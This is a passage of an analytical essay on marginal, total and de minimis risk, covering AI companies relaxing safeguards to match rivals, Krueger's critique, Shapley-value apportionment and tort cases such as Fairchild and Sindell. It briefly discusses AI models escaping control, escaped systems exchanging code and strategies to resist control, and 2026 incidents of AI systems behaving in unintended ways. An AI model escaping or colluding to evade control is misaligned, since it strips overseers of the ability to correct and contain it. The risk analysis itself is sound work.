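These errors can defeat even a rule that a company must stay safer than its rival. Suppose two companies each stop 90% of misuse attempts, but each underestimates the other's rate by ten percentage points. Each is willing to lower its own rate to one point above its estimate of the other's. The first company thinks its rival stops 80%, so it drops to 81%. The rival now thinks the first company stops 71%, so it drops to 72%. The first responds by dropping to 63%, and each still believes it is the safer of the two.

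OpenAI's other conditions could prevent this, because it must rigorously confirm the rival's position and share information about its own position. Whether the conditions would work depends on how much evidence a company demands before it acts.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Even with perfect information, a company might add a lot of risk by matching a laxer rival. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk to stay the same.

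For marginal risk reasoning to hold, bad actors would have to know about the rival's model. Suppose ten people want help with an attack. One has found an obscure chatbot with no safeguards, and the other nine know only a famous one that refuses to help. If the famous company removes its safeguards to match its rival, nine more people can get help, even though that help was already available elsewhere.

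Switching to the rival's model would also have to be easy. It usually is, but a model that people download and run themselves may require expensive hardware and technical skill. Someone who can't manage that might still use a website with weak safeguards.

Finally, bad actors would have to gain nothing from using the two models together. Suppose an attack has two difficult steps. One model gives an attacker an 80% chance of completing the first step and a 10% chance of completing the second, and the other model reverses those chances. An attacker has an 8% chance of completing both steps with either model alone, but a 64% chance with both. Williams and colleagues consider this condition the least likely of the three to hold, because different models often have different strengths.

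If all three conditions hold, a company that weakens its safeguards may add almost nothing to today's risk, but it makes the risk harder to remove. A single repair or court order is enough to end the danger when only the rival has weak safeguards. Once both companies do, both have to change, and each can truthfully say that changing alone would achieve little.

Accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or worsening a user's mental illness, increase with the number of users. Suppose weak safeguards lead to serious harm for one user in a million each year. A company with 300 million users that adopts those safeguards adds 300 victims a year to any the rival already harms, unless its users would otherwise have used an equally lax model.

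The case for relaxing safeguards to match a rival is weakest for loss of control, because each company's model could escape separately. As with Krueger's two laboratories, a second independent 1% risk nearly doubles the total. If a careful company with a 0.2% risk relaxes its safeguards to match a rival at 1%, the total risk rises from 1.2% to 1.99%. That rise is nearly as large as the 0.8-point increase in the company's own risk.

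Williams and colleagues warn that escaped systems might also interact, for example by exchanging code and strategies that make them harder to control. But companies use similar methods, so one hidden flaw could affect all their models. As in the shared-technology example, this greatly reduces the risk one company adds only if a flawed model would probably cause a catastrophe.

A company may be legally liable for a harm even if the harm would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

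### How small steps add up

Krueger also objects that a company can pass any marginal test by moving in smaller steps. If a rule bars a company from releasing a model that adds a full percentage point of risk, the company can instead release ten models that add a tenth of a point each, as long as each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. The rule therefore doesn't limit how fast risk grows.

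Risk accumulates faster when more companies add to it. In Krueger's example, ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, for a total increase of 10%. If each company adds an independent risk of one percentage point every month, the exact total is 9.6% after one month and 70% after a year, even though every company can report each month that it added only 1%.

A fixed baseline prevents this kind of accumulation from going unnoticed. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold compares a model's help with what a team could do if the best AI models of 2023 were still the best in the world. A later model can't seem safe merely because last month's model was almost as dangerous. But this baseline only helps determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead, it can still compare itself with its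 current rivals.

Companies can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic did for automated research and new weapons between the February and August reports. Some revisions correct mistakes, and Anthropic says the research threshold has been difficult to define. Mowshowitz still expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. If that happened repeatedly, risk could build up as it does with a moving baseline.

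Krueger also calls the reasoning anti-cooperative. In his view, developers should agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, whereas a policy based on marginal risk assumes they have no such agreement. Williams and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. If one company weakened its safeguards, that could lead many others to do the same.

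### Does a third developer matter?

Krueger estimates that there are three to ten frontier AI developers. As a rough calculation, he divides the total risk by that number to get each developer's marginal risk. He argues that if the total risk of human extinction is unacceptable, a third or a tenth of it is unlikely to be acceptable.

One reader replied with a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system has a 10% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it prevents any dangerous successor, and otherwise it kills everyone. The total risk is therefore 90% of the chance that at least one developer succeeds.

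| Number of developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Total risk | What the last developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Krueger's rough calculation would assign the third developer almost 30 percentage points, ten times too many. The example uses the earlier formula for a shared danger, q(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ), with q = 90% and r = 80%. The developers share a danger here because only the first system decides the outcome, no matter how many other developers might have built one.

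Krueger accepted that his calculation was too simple and replied that it is more accurate when the risk is smaller. That is true if the risk is smaller because other developers are unlikely to build the system, but not if it is smaller only because the system is unlikely to be unsafe. If the chance that the system is unsafe falls from 90% to 1%, three developers create a total risk of just under 1%, but the third still adds only a thirtieth of it. If that chance stays at 90% but each developer has only a 5% chance of building the system, the total is 12.8% and the third adds 4.1 points, nearly a third.

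The reader's result also depends on a safe system being able to stop every later one. Without that protection, each developer would have a separate 72% chance of causing the catastrophe, and the third would add 5.6 points. The example also leaves out the effect that the racing model describes, in which a third competitor makes the other two hurry. If the third developer's arrival cut everyone's chance of making a safe system from 10% to 5%, the total risk of catastrophe would rise to 94.2%, and that developer would add 7.8 points.

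The reader agreed with Krueger that such calculations leave out the possibility of coordination. If all three developers stopped, the risk would fall from 89.28% to zero, and the last one to stop would remove 72 percentage points. Krueger pointed out that with a risk this large, a developer would probably not want to build the system even if it had no competitors. The developers would then be in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

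### If the careful company stops

Another reader told Krueger that he had missed the real argument for companies such as Anthropic. The reader said people join them because they think their work improves the odds of a good future, not because they think it adds only a little risk. Krueger answered that he was criticising marginal risk as an accepted concept in AI policy, not any individual's reasons for working there.

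The argument the reader describes is the companies' strongest, and it resembles Anthropic's argument for its policy. We can test it with the example of the three developers. Suppose the third developer is more careful and has a 30% chance of making its system safe, compared with 10% for each of the other two. If it stays out, the total risk is 86.4%. If it takes part and each developer is equally likely to be first, the risk is 82.7%, so the careful company would make a catastrophe more likely by pausing alone.

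To lower the risk at all, the company needs at least a 19% chance of making a safe system, nearly twice its rivals' chance. Its rivals must also be very likely to build the system without it. If each developer has only a 5% chance of building the system, the careful company raises the total risk from 8.8% to 11.9% by joining, because it usually adds a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

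The company must also avoid making its rivals more dangerous. If its participation cut their chance of making a safe system from 10% to 5%, the total would be 86.0%, and nearly all the benefit of its own care would disappear. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discusses several ways its work speeds up AI development elsewhere. Other developers train their models on the outputs of its models, use its models in their research, and learn from its discoveries. Its success also attracts investment to the industry. Anthropic can't count all the resulting risk as "unavoidably posed" by others, because some of it would not exist without Anthropic. The substitution formula includes this effect as the change in the remaining rivals' risk.

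Even if a complete pause by one company would make the world less safe, a partial slowdown may not. Several researchers and industry leaders have called for slower AI development. Cotra reports that after a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems behaved in unintended ways, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, to improve safety. These decisions show that leading companies can slow part of their work without an agreement that binds every competitor. But because both companies slowed down in the same period, the decisions provide little evidence about what would happen if only one did.

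## Can a risk be ignored because it is small?

Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" implies that some risks are low enough to neglect. Regulators call such risks de minimis, and they treat a risk as zero if its probability is below a de minimis threshold.

Regulators want thresholds partly because legislatures write absolute rules. Fiksel notes in *De Minimis Risk* that American statutes on environmental and technological risk often contain requirements that nobody can realistically meet. A law against any food additive that can cause cancer, for example, would ban one that caused a single case every thousand years. A threshold makes such a law workable and leaves the regulator's staff more time for larger dangers.

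There is little agreement on how improbable a risk must be before it can be ignored. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) cites proposed thresholds of one in 10,000 and one in a million, while the philosopher Martin Peterson treats one in a trillion as a figure that nobody disputes. The highest of these figures is 100 million times the lowest.

Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. A patient who accepts a large risk of side effects because a medicine is likely to help has still weighed that risk. Someone who applies a de minimis threshold leaves out any risk below it before weighing anything.

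### Why some philosophers discount tiny probabilities

Some philosophers would use a threshold in every decision, because the standard theory of rational choice leads to strange choices when probabilities are tiny. Under that theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes two cases where maximizing expected value goes wrong. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, so someone maximizing expected value would pay any price to play. Yet the chance of winning more than $1,000 is only one in 512. In Pascal's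 Mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. However unlikely the story is, the stranger can always promise enough to make paying look worthwhile.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people who maximize expected utility in such cases will probably end up needlessly poor. He concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this solution to the St. Petersburg game in 1714, according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that defends a version of it.

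### Ten thousand projects just under the line

Suppose a regulator treats any risk of catastrophe below one in 10,000 as zero, and 10,000 independent projects each fall just below that threshold. The regulator would approve every project and put their total risk at zero, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe would be about 63%.

The verdict also depends on what the regulator counts as one project. The table shows a programme of a hundred trials, each with a risk of one in 20,000. In each trial, five different accidents are equally likely to cause the catastrophe.

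| What the regulator judges | Risk | Verdict at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One type of accident in one trial | 1 in 100,000 | Ignore |
| One trial | 1 in 20,000 | Ignore |
| Ten trials in one year | 1 in 2,000 | Count |
| The whole programme | 1 in 200 | Count |

The danger is the same in every row, so an applicant who wants approval can submit a hundred applications instead of one, and a regulator who wants to refuse can insist on judging the whole programme.

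This grouping problem also arises within a single gamble. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number, such as a million. The average prize is then about $500,000, so the game is clearly worth playing. But each prize has a probability of less than one in a million, so a person who ignored chances that small would ignore every possible result. Pruss supports discounting and offers this as a reason to define it more carefully.

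One remedy is to pool outcomes until their combined probability reaches the threshold. That works for Pruss's game, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out a new difficulty. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a lottery offers a $10 million prize and a $1 prize, each with a chance of one in 1.5 million. Neither prize is likely enough to count alone. Pooled, they have a chance of 1.3 in a million and an average value of about $5 million, so adding the $1 prize makes the jackpot count. The essay therefore proposes pooling only prizes of similar size, but someone still has to decide how similar they must be.

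Grouping outcomes by their value can even lead the rule to favour the worse of two options. Kosonen compares two space programmes that could extend humanity's future beyond the billion years it has left on Earth. The first gives a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. The second gives a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion, and it never does better than the first. With a threshold just above 2% (far too high, but convenient for the example), the rule ignores the chance of five billion years in both programmes. It then recommends the second because a 4% chance of two billion years is better than a 3% chance.

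### Parfit's nuclear engineers

Derek Parfit argued against ignoring tiny chances in *Correspondence* (1981), a letter to a philosophy journal. He accepted that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But most people would not say the same of a nuclear engineer who faced a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The large number of people roughly offsets the small chance, since the expected number of deaths is one.

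*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) adds a second argument, based on repetition. Suppose each component in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe. If engineers ignored chances of that size, they would do nothing about any of the components. With 100 such components in each of 100 reactors, the world would run the risk 10,000 times a day and a million times in 100 days. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 63%.

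The argument from repetition is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on expected value. Someone who thinks only large probabilities matter should still object to a policy that will probably destroy a reactor within months.

The argument from high stakes is more controversial. Parfit wrote that when the stakes are very high, "no chance, however small, should be ignored", but the same principle could justify paying the stranger in Pascal's Mugging. An engineer's estimate usually has some evidence behind it and the stranger's promise has none, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. A threshold based only on probability can't reflect that difference.

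### A sure death that nobody counts

Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that rational decision-making should not use a de minimis threshold. They first consider other ways to define a negligible risk, such as ignoring any risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. Like the asteroid test for colliders, this rule would excuse avoidable harm because similar harm occurs naturally, and some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious.

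Another proposal is to ignore a risk if nobody could later detect the harm. Lundgren and Stefánsson recount a counterexample from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise people's chance of death by half a percentage point. In a group of 1,000, each substance kills about five people. If the background risk is zero, investigators can identify the victims. If it is 1%, they can tell only that the substance killed about five of the fifteen who died. If it is 10%, they can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation, even though the substance still kills about five people. By this standard, a project in a dangerous field could look harmless because the other projects cause so much harm.

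Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a threshold must depend on how many people are at risk, because one in 10,000 means something different for a village than for the world. But then the same risk can be negligible for a small group and not for a larger one. Suppose a chemical carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death, and a regulator treats that as negligible for groups of up to 100,000 people. In a town of that size, the chance that anyone dies is about 10%, so the town ignores the risk. If a hundred such towns do the same, about ten people will die, and at least one death is almost certain.

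To avoid this, the regulator would have to consider the whole population over time, which would mean predicting how many people the chemical will eventually reach and which other chemicals will come into use. Lundgren and Stefánsson think that nobody can make these predictions, and that a rule meant to save effort would no longer save any if it required them.

A separate objection applies to any rule that treats risks below some threshold as exactly zero. Suppose two playground paints are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the rule ranks the paints as equally good, although the safer one is plainly better. Under the rule, there would also be no reason to take a free safety measure against such a risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude a possibility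 will refuse every bet on it. A laboratory that treated its leak risk as zero would see no value in insurance against leaks, even at a very low price.

These objections are strong against a threshold as a principle of rational choice, but weaker against a threshold as a working rule for an agency. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, respond to Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as useful in practice. An agency could add up the risks once, when it sets the threshold. If it expects at most a hundred projects and sets the threshold at one in a million, the risks it ignores can't total more than one in 10,000. Its staff can then apply the rule quickly, while still choosing the safer of two options when it costs no more. If 5,000 projects apply, the agency has to lower the threshold to keep the same limit on total risk.

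Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) proposes ignoring possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal, a standard that doesn't use probability. Lundgren and Stefánsson's *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023) raises three objections, and Smith replies to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Whoever is right, abnormality is a poor guide to the total risk from a field. Each of 10,000 projects might cause a catastrophe only through some bizarre chain of events, but it could still be likely that at least one of them will.

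### Widening the group

Defenders of a threshold usually reply that it should apply to a whole series of choices. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* considers a driver whose risk of death is one in a million per 500 miles, or about two in a billion per mile. A driver who ignored risks that small and judged each mile separately would never wear a seatbelt. But the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, so the essay advises people to decide whether to commit to wearing one in general. According to Kosonen, Monton also evaluates one person's similar choices together.

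This solves the seatbelt problem but leaves unclear which choices to combine. Cycling carries a one-in-a-million risk of death per 35 miles. Suppose someone who ignores risks below one in a million will drive 300 miles and cycle 20 in their whole life. Each risk is about 0.6 in a million, which is below the threshold, but the total is above it. The essay tentatively suggests combining all decisions that might kill the person.

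Adding up risks over one person's lifetime is also not enough when many people face the same choice. A commenter on the essay imagined eight billion people, each choosing between a trivial inconvenience and a one-in-a-million chance of an awful experience. If everyone ignores chances that small, about 8,000 people have the awful experience, which everyone agrees is worse than eight billion trivial inconveniences. *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* makes the related point that discounting by individuals can fail to match discounting for the population. The essay's author was inclined to call the 8,000 unlucky and their choices rational, but was much more willing to add up risks that fell on other people. Laboratories and reactors endanger other people, so even the author's position favours adding up the risks across a field.

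A regulator can instead apply the threshold to its own policy. A policy of approving every project with a risk below one in 10,000 fails if 10,000 such projects are likely to apply, because the policy carries a 63% risk. This removes the advantage of splitting a programme into a hundred applications. But the regulator still has to decide whether the policy covers this year's influenza trials or thirty years of research on every pathogen. And if the policy fails, the regulator needs another way to choose which projects to refuse.

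The field is a less arbitrary group than a policy or a lifetime, because its members could all cause the same catastrophe. An example from Kosonen's work shows why someone who ignores small chances might need to consider a group this large as a whole. In the example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it, at a small cost. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent chance of one in 20,000. If they are all used, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds. But if every operator ignores chances under one in 10,000, none will think trying is worth the small cost, and the asteroid will hit.

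Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities have to consider whether everyone together has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. She calls this Collective Difference-Making and offers two interpretations. People could lower the threshold below which they ignore a probability until doing so no longer leads to collective disasters, or they could judge everyone's choices together and ignore nothing if the combined probability is above the threshold.

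Kosonen also describes the problems this creates. Nobody knows how many other people face similar choices, or whether future generations and intelligent aliens should count among them. Whether a risk can be ignored can also depend on what distant strangers do. Suppose the only laboratory in a field has a risk of one in 20,000, which the regulator ignores. Two similar laboratories then open on another continent, raising the total to 1.5 in 10,000. The first laboratory's risk now counts, although the laboratory itself has not changed and its marginal risk has fallen very slightly.

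The boundary of a field also depends on how broadly we define the catastrophe. Influenza laboratories form one field if the catastrophe is an influenza pandemic, but they belong with AI companies if it is human extinction from any cause. The broader the group, the fewer risks fall below the threshold, and once the group includes every decision that could harm anyone, hardly any risk is small enough to ignore. The commenter suspected that this leads back to maximizing expected value. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when people consider the larger series each decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to always choose the option with the highest expected value.

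### Small chances of preventing a disaster

The same reasoning applies to people who try to prevent catastrophes. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis (2023) observes that pilots practise for emergencies they will probably never face, and that people admire them for it. Buildings collapse perhaps once per million structure-years or less, thanks to careful work at every stage from design to maintenance. Because engineers design buildings so that a single failure should not cause a disaster, one more careful inspection rarely prevents a collapse. But if every inspector took less care for that reason, buildings would collapse more often.

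Parfit used elections to show that a tiny chance of making a difference can justify the effort. He cited an estimate that one vote in a large, closely contested state had a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. The country then had 200 million people, so the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was twice the average benefit to each American of that candidate winning. Voting was therefore worthwhile if that average benefit was more than half the burden of voting.

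The simplest estimate of one person's contribution to a field is the joint chance of success divided by the number of contributors. Kosonen discusses a donor who could give $10,000 to AI safety and reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 10 billion. She also cites an estimate that $1 billion would reduce it by at least one in 100,000. A billion dollars is 100,000 such donations, so the donor's figure is one in 100,000 divided by the number of donations. This assumes that every donation reduces the risk equally.

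Returns may diminish, however. If the first $100 million achieved half the reduction and the remaining $900 million achieved the other half, an early donation would do nine times as much good as a late one of the same size. The difference is larger in the asteroid example. Dividing the joint chance of 99.3% among the 100,000 systems gives each about one in 100,000. But if all the others are going to try, the last system matters only if they all miss, so it adds only about one in three million. If the asteroid would kill eight billion people, that still saves about 2,700 lives in expectation, which easily justifies a small cost. But an operator who relied on the average share would overestimate the last system's contribution by a factor of about thirty.

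A contribution may achieve nothing if it duplicates what others have done. In one of Parfit's examples, a thousand people have each poured a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. The cart is full, so another pint would only overflow. In another example, four people have to stand on a platform to save a hundred trapped miners. If three are already there, the fourth saves all hundred, far more than an equal share of 25, while a fifth saves nobody. But if there is a 10% chance that one of the four will step off, the fifth person saves ten miners in expectation. A second safety inspection is valuable for the same reason, provided the second inspector might notice what the first one missed, which is unlikely if both use the same faulty checklist.

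The joint chance may also be tiny. Kosonen imagines an enormous number of people who all pay the stranger in Pascal's Mugging. Every reward depends on whether the stranger has magical powers, so the chance that anyone receives one is no higher than if one person paid. Similarly, if 10,000 researchers all worked on a defence that depended on a physical effect with a one in a billion chance of being real, their joint chance of success could not exceed one in a billion. Even if success would save eight billion people, their work would save at most eight lives in expectation, or 0.0008 per researcher.

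Kosonen argues that her donor is in a better position, because all the donors together have a non-negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe. If a discounter has to consider that joint chance, the threshold gives the donor no reason to ignore AI safety. If the discounter can ignore it, discounting leads to outcomes like the asteroid strike, which is a reason to reject discounting.

Another commenter on the essay objected that one person has hardly any influence over humanity's strategy, so it is unclear why everyone's joint chance should guide one person's choice. Kosonen mentions several possible answers. One is that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Another comes from evidential decision theory, on which people should treat their own choice as evidence of what similar people will do. This second answer works only if the others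 are similar. If most donors will give or not give for reasons of their own, one donor's choice is weak evidence of what the others will do.

Someone who accepts expected value doesn't need either answer. A one in 10 billion reduction in the risk of killing eight billion people saves 0.8 expected lives, and the donor can compare that with other uses of the money. Kosonen assumes the same $10,000 would save about two lives if given to a malaria charity. Counting only people alive today, the malaria charity does more good, even though donors to AI safety have a substantial joint chance of success. The comparison could easily favour AI safety if the donor also counts future generations.

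## How can a field's total risk be limited and divided?

The estimate for Kosonen's donor was an equal share of what all the donors could achieve together. Equal shares are easy to calculate, but they seem unfair when one project is far more dangerous than the rest. Courts need a better rule for deciding who pays after a disaster, and so does a regulator that wants to cap a field's total risk and divide the allowed risk among projects.

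### Who answers for the overlap?

If three independent projects each have an isolated risk of 50%, the total risk is 87.5%. Given the other two, each project adds only 12.5 percentage points, because there is a 75% chance that at least one of the others causes the catastrophe anyway. The three marginal risks add up to 37.5 points, which leaves 50 points that are not assigned to any project. Those 50 points are the probability that two or three projects fail, in which case each project's owner can truthfully say that the catastrophe would have happened without it.

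Adding up the isolated risks instead gives 150%, which is more than the total. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always divides the total exactly. It is the average of what a project adds when the projects join the field one at a time, taken over every possible order. Here a project adds 50 percentage points if it joins first, 25 if it joins second and 12.5 if it joins third. Each position is equally likely, so the project's share is 29.2 points.

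| Method | Share of each 50% project | Sum of shares | Share of each 1% project | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated risk | 50 points | 150 | 1 point | 3 |
| Marginal risk | 12.5 points | 37.5 | 0.98 points | 2.94 |
| Shapley value | 29.2 points | 87.5 | 0.99 points | 2.97 |

The three methods nearly agree for three 1% risks, where the total is 2.97%. But they can disagree even in a fairly safe field if the projects share a danger. In the earlier example, where the technology has a 2% chance of being dangerous and r is 50%, ten projects create a total risk of almost 2%. Their marginal risks add up to about 0.02 percentage points, a hundredth of the total, while the Shapley value gives each project 0.2 points.

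If projects endanger one another, their marginal risks add up to more than the total risk. Suppose eleven projects each have an isolated risk of 0.1%, and each pair adds 0.01 percentage points. The total is about 1.65%. Adding any one project to the other ten raises the total by 0.2 points, and these eleven increases sum to 2.2 points because they count each pair's risk twice. The Shapley value splits each pair's risk equally between its two members, so each project's share is 0.15 points.

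Some people would also use the Shapley value to make decisions. Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values* (2019) describes two donors who have $1,000 each. If both give to the same charity, their money does 15 units of good, but neither gift achieves anything without the other, so each donor's marginal impact is 15. If they give to two other charities instead, each gift does 10 units of good on its own. The second plan does more good in total, 20 units against 15, but donors who each maximise their own marginal impact would prefer the first. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 under the first plan and 10 under the second, so donors who maximise their Shapley values would choose the second.

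But suppose Bob has already given to the joint charity and can't take the money back. Alice can now complete the 15 units or do 10 elsewhere, in which case Bob's gift will be wasted. She should join him, even though her Shapley value would be higher if she didn't. Relying on Shapley values could lead to the same mistake with the three 50% projects. Suppose closing one of them would be as bad as adding 20 points of risk, and the other two will carry on regardless. The closure would remove only 12.5 points, so it isn't worthwhile, but a regulator who looked at the Shapley share of 29.2 points would order it.

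Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding on one project when the others are fixed, and total risk is the right one for deciding on the whole group. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a bill or budget among the group's members. Isolated risk is the most practical basis for a safety standard because it doesn't change when a rival opens or closes.

The Shapley value is also hard to calculate for a large and varied field. Twenty projects can form more than a million groups, and an assessor needs to know the total risk of each group. The assessor can calculate those totals with a formula if the risks are independent, but nobody has observed most of the groups.

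### When nobody's care would have prevented the harm

Courts usually decide whether a careless person caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened "but for" the carelessness. This marginal test fails when two causes overlap. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss two campers who each leave a fire burning. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so under the but-for test neither camper caused the loss.

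Lawyers have long regarded that result as unacceptable. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats each fire as a cause, as do the *Principles of European Tort Law*. Ferey and Dehez explain that a person can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it. They propose the Shapley value as a benchmark for dividing the cost. For example, if one camper has paid for the whole lodge and wants the other to pay a share, each would owe half under this benchmark.

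In another standard example, three people carelessly lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff. Moving the car took only two people, so no one person was necessary or sufficient. The test under the American rule is whether each person belonged to some group just large enough to cause the harm, and all three did. The Shapley value assigns each person a third, because a person adds the whole harm when pushing second and nothing when pushing first or third.

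The but-for test can also weaken people's reasons to be careful. Suppose two companies must each spend $10,000 to prevent a fire that would destroy a $1 million building. If both are careful, a company that stopped would owe $1 million, so both stay careful. If both are careless, neither is liable, because the fire would have happened even if one of them had been careful, so neither gains by spending the $10,000. The law has in effect created a stag hunt like the one between the two countries with reactors. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) shows that the wasteful outcome, in which both are careless, is possible only when the injurers' marginal contributions add up to less than the total harm. Earlier economists had defended the but-for test on the grounds that mutual care is stable, but mutual neglect can be stable too.

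If each careless company instead owed its Shapley share, it would pay $500,000 if both were careless and $1 million if it alone was. Spending $10,000 would then be the better choice whatever the other company did. Lando and Schweizer find that the group-based American rule also gives people good reasons to be careful, but they prefer the Shapley value, partly because it can take account of carelessness that happens to prevent some other harm.

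Lando and Schweizer give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug that would have killed a patient and a nurse who forgets to give it. The patient survives, but gets worse for lack of treatment. If the death would have counted as a loss of 100 and the setback counts as 10, the doctor's Shapley share is 50 and the nurse's is minus 40. The shares add up to the actual harm of 10, but few courts would make a doctor pay five times that harm or reward a nurse for forgetting. Lando and Schweizer had found no real case of this kind.

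When injurers make each other's harm worse, they pay too much in total under the but-for test. Lando and Schweizer imagine two firms whose pollution does harm equal to the square of their total emissions. Each may emit 10 units, but one emits 15 and the other 25, so the harm is 1,600 instead of 400. Under the but-for test, each firm pays for the harm that would have been avoided if it alone had kept to its limit, which is 375 for the first and 975 for the second. Together they pay 1,350, although their carelessness added only 1,200. Under the Shapley value, they pay 300 and 900, which add up to 1,200.

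Courts, like risk assessors, need a baseline for these comparisons. Suppose due care requires a ten-foot wall around a cricket field, the owner builds a nine-foot wall, and a ball flies over at eleven feet and hurts someone. The owner caused the injury if the baseline is no cricket, but not if it is a ten-foot wall, which the ball would also have cleared. Lando and Schweizer report near agreement that courts compare the harm with what would have happened under due care. Under this rule, nobody is liable for the risk that remains when every project is careful, which can be large in a field with many projects. Strict liability covers that risk too, because it makes a project pay for any harm it causes, even if it was careful.

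Other harms occur in stages, as when one laboratory ships a live pathogen by mistake and another then handles it carelessly. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez apply the same method to such sequences. Suppose a driver injures a pedestrian, causing $60,000 of harm, and a careless surgeon then adds $40,000. The driver bears all of the first loss because the surgeon had no part in it, and they split the second equally because it needed both of them. The driver's share is therefore $80,000 and the surgeon's is $20,000.

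### Asbestos, and a drug with 200 makers

The problem is harder when one party caused the whole harm but nobody can find out which. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, can take decades to appear, and doctors can't tell whose fibres caused it. If two employers exposed a worker equally, each has a 50% chance of having caused the cancer. The ordinary test requires the worker to show that a particular employer more likely than not caused it, so neither is liable.

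In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made an exception by allowing a worker to recover damages from any employer whose negligence had materially increased the risk of the disease. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the same court decided that each employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Parliament reversed that ruling for mesothelioma within months, so each employer is again liable for the full amount and has to recover the others' shares from them.

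The difference matters when some employers have gone out of business. Suppose three employers exposed a worker equally, the damages are £300,000 and only one employer can still pay. The worker would get £100,000 under *Barker* but gets £300,000 under the Act. Parliament decided that the surviving employer (or its insurer), not the victim, should bear the missing employers' shares.

The exception applies even when a defendant added much less than the background risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld an award against a company whose asbestos had raised a woman's risk by only 18% above the risk from the general environment. English law does not extend the exception to every disease.

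American courts found another solution for diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could prove which company's pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed a plaintiff to sue makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its own share unless it could prove it had not made the pills her mother took.

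Market-share liability works because the errors average out. A company that sold 10% of the pills probably caused about 10% of the cancers. If it pays 10% of every award, it sometimes pays for another company's victims, but its total payments roughly match the harm it caused. New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). A company that sold the drug for use in pregnancy had to pay its share even if it could prove that it had not supplied the plaintiff's mother, because it was paying for the risk it had created for everyone.

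Both methods come close to charging for risk, but only after someone has been harmed. They suit repeatable harms with many victims, where errors can average out over many cases. Errors can't average out over a catastrophe that happens only once, and there may be no court to hear the case.

### Turning a total into a limit for each project

A regulator can instead divide the risk in advance. Suppose a country decides that a field of 50 similar facilities may have a total risk of at most 1% per century. Those facilities will run for 5,000 facility-years, so the annual limit p for each one must satisfy:

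1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 1%

This gives a limit of about 2 in a million a year. Simple division of 1% by 5,000 gives almost the same answer.

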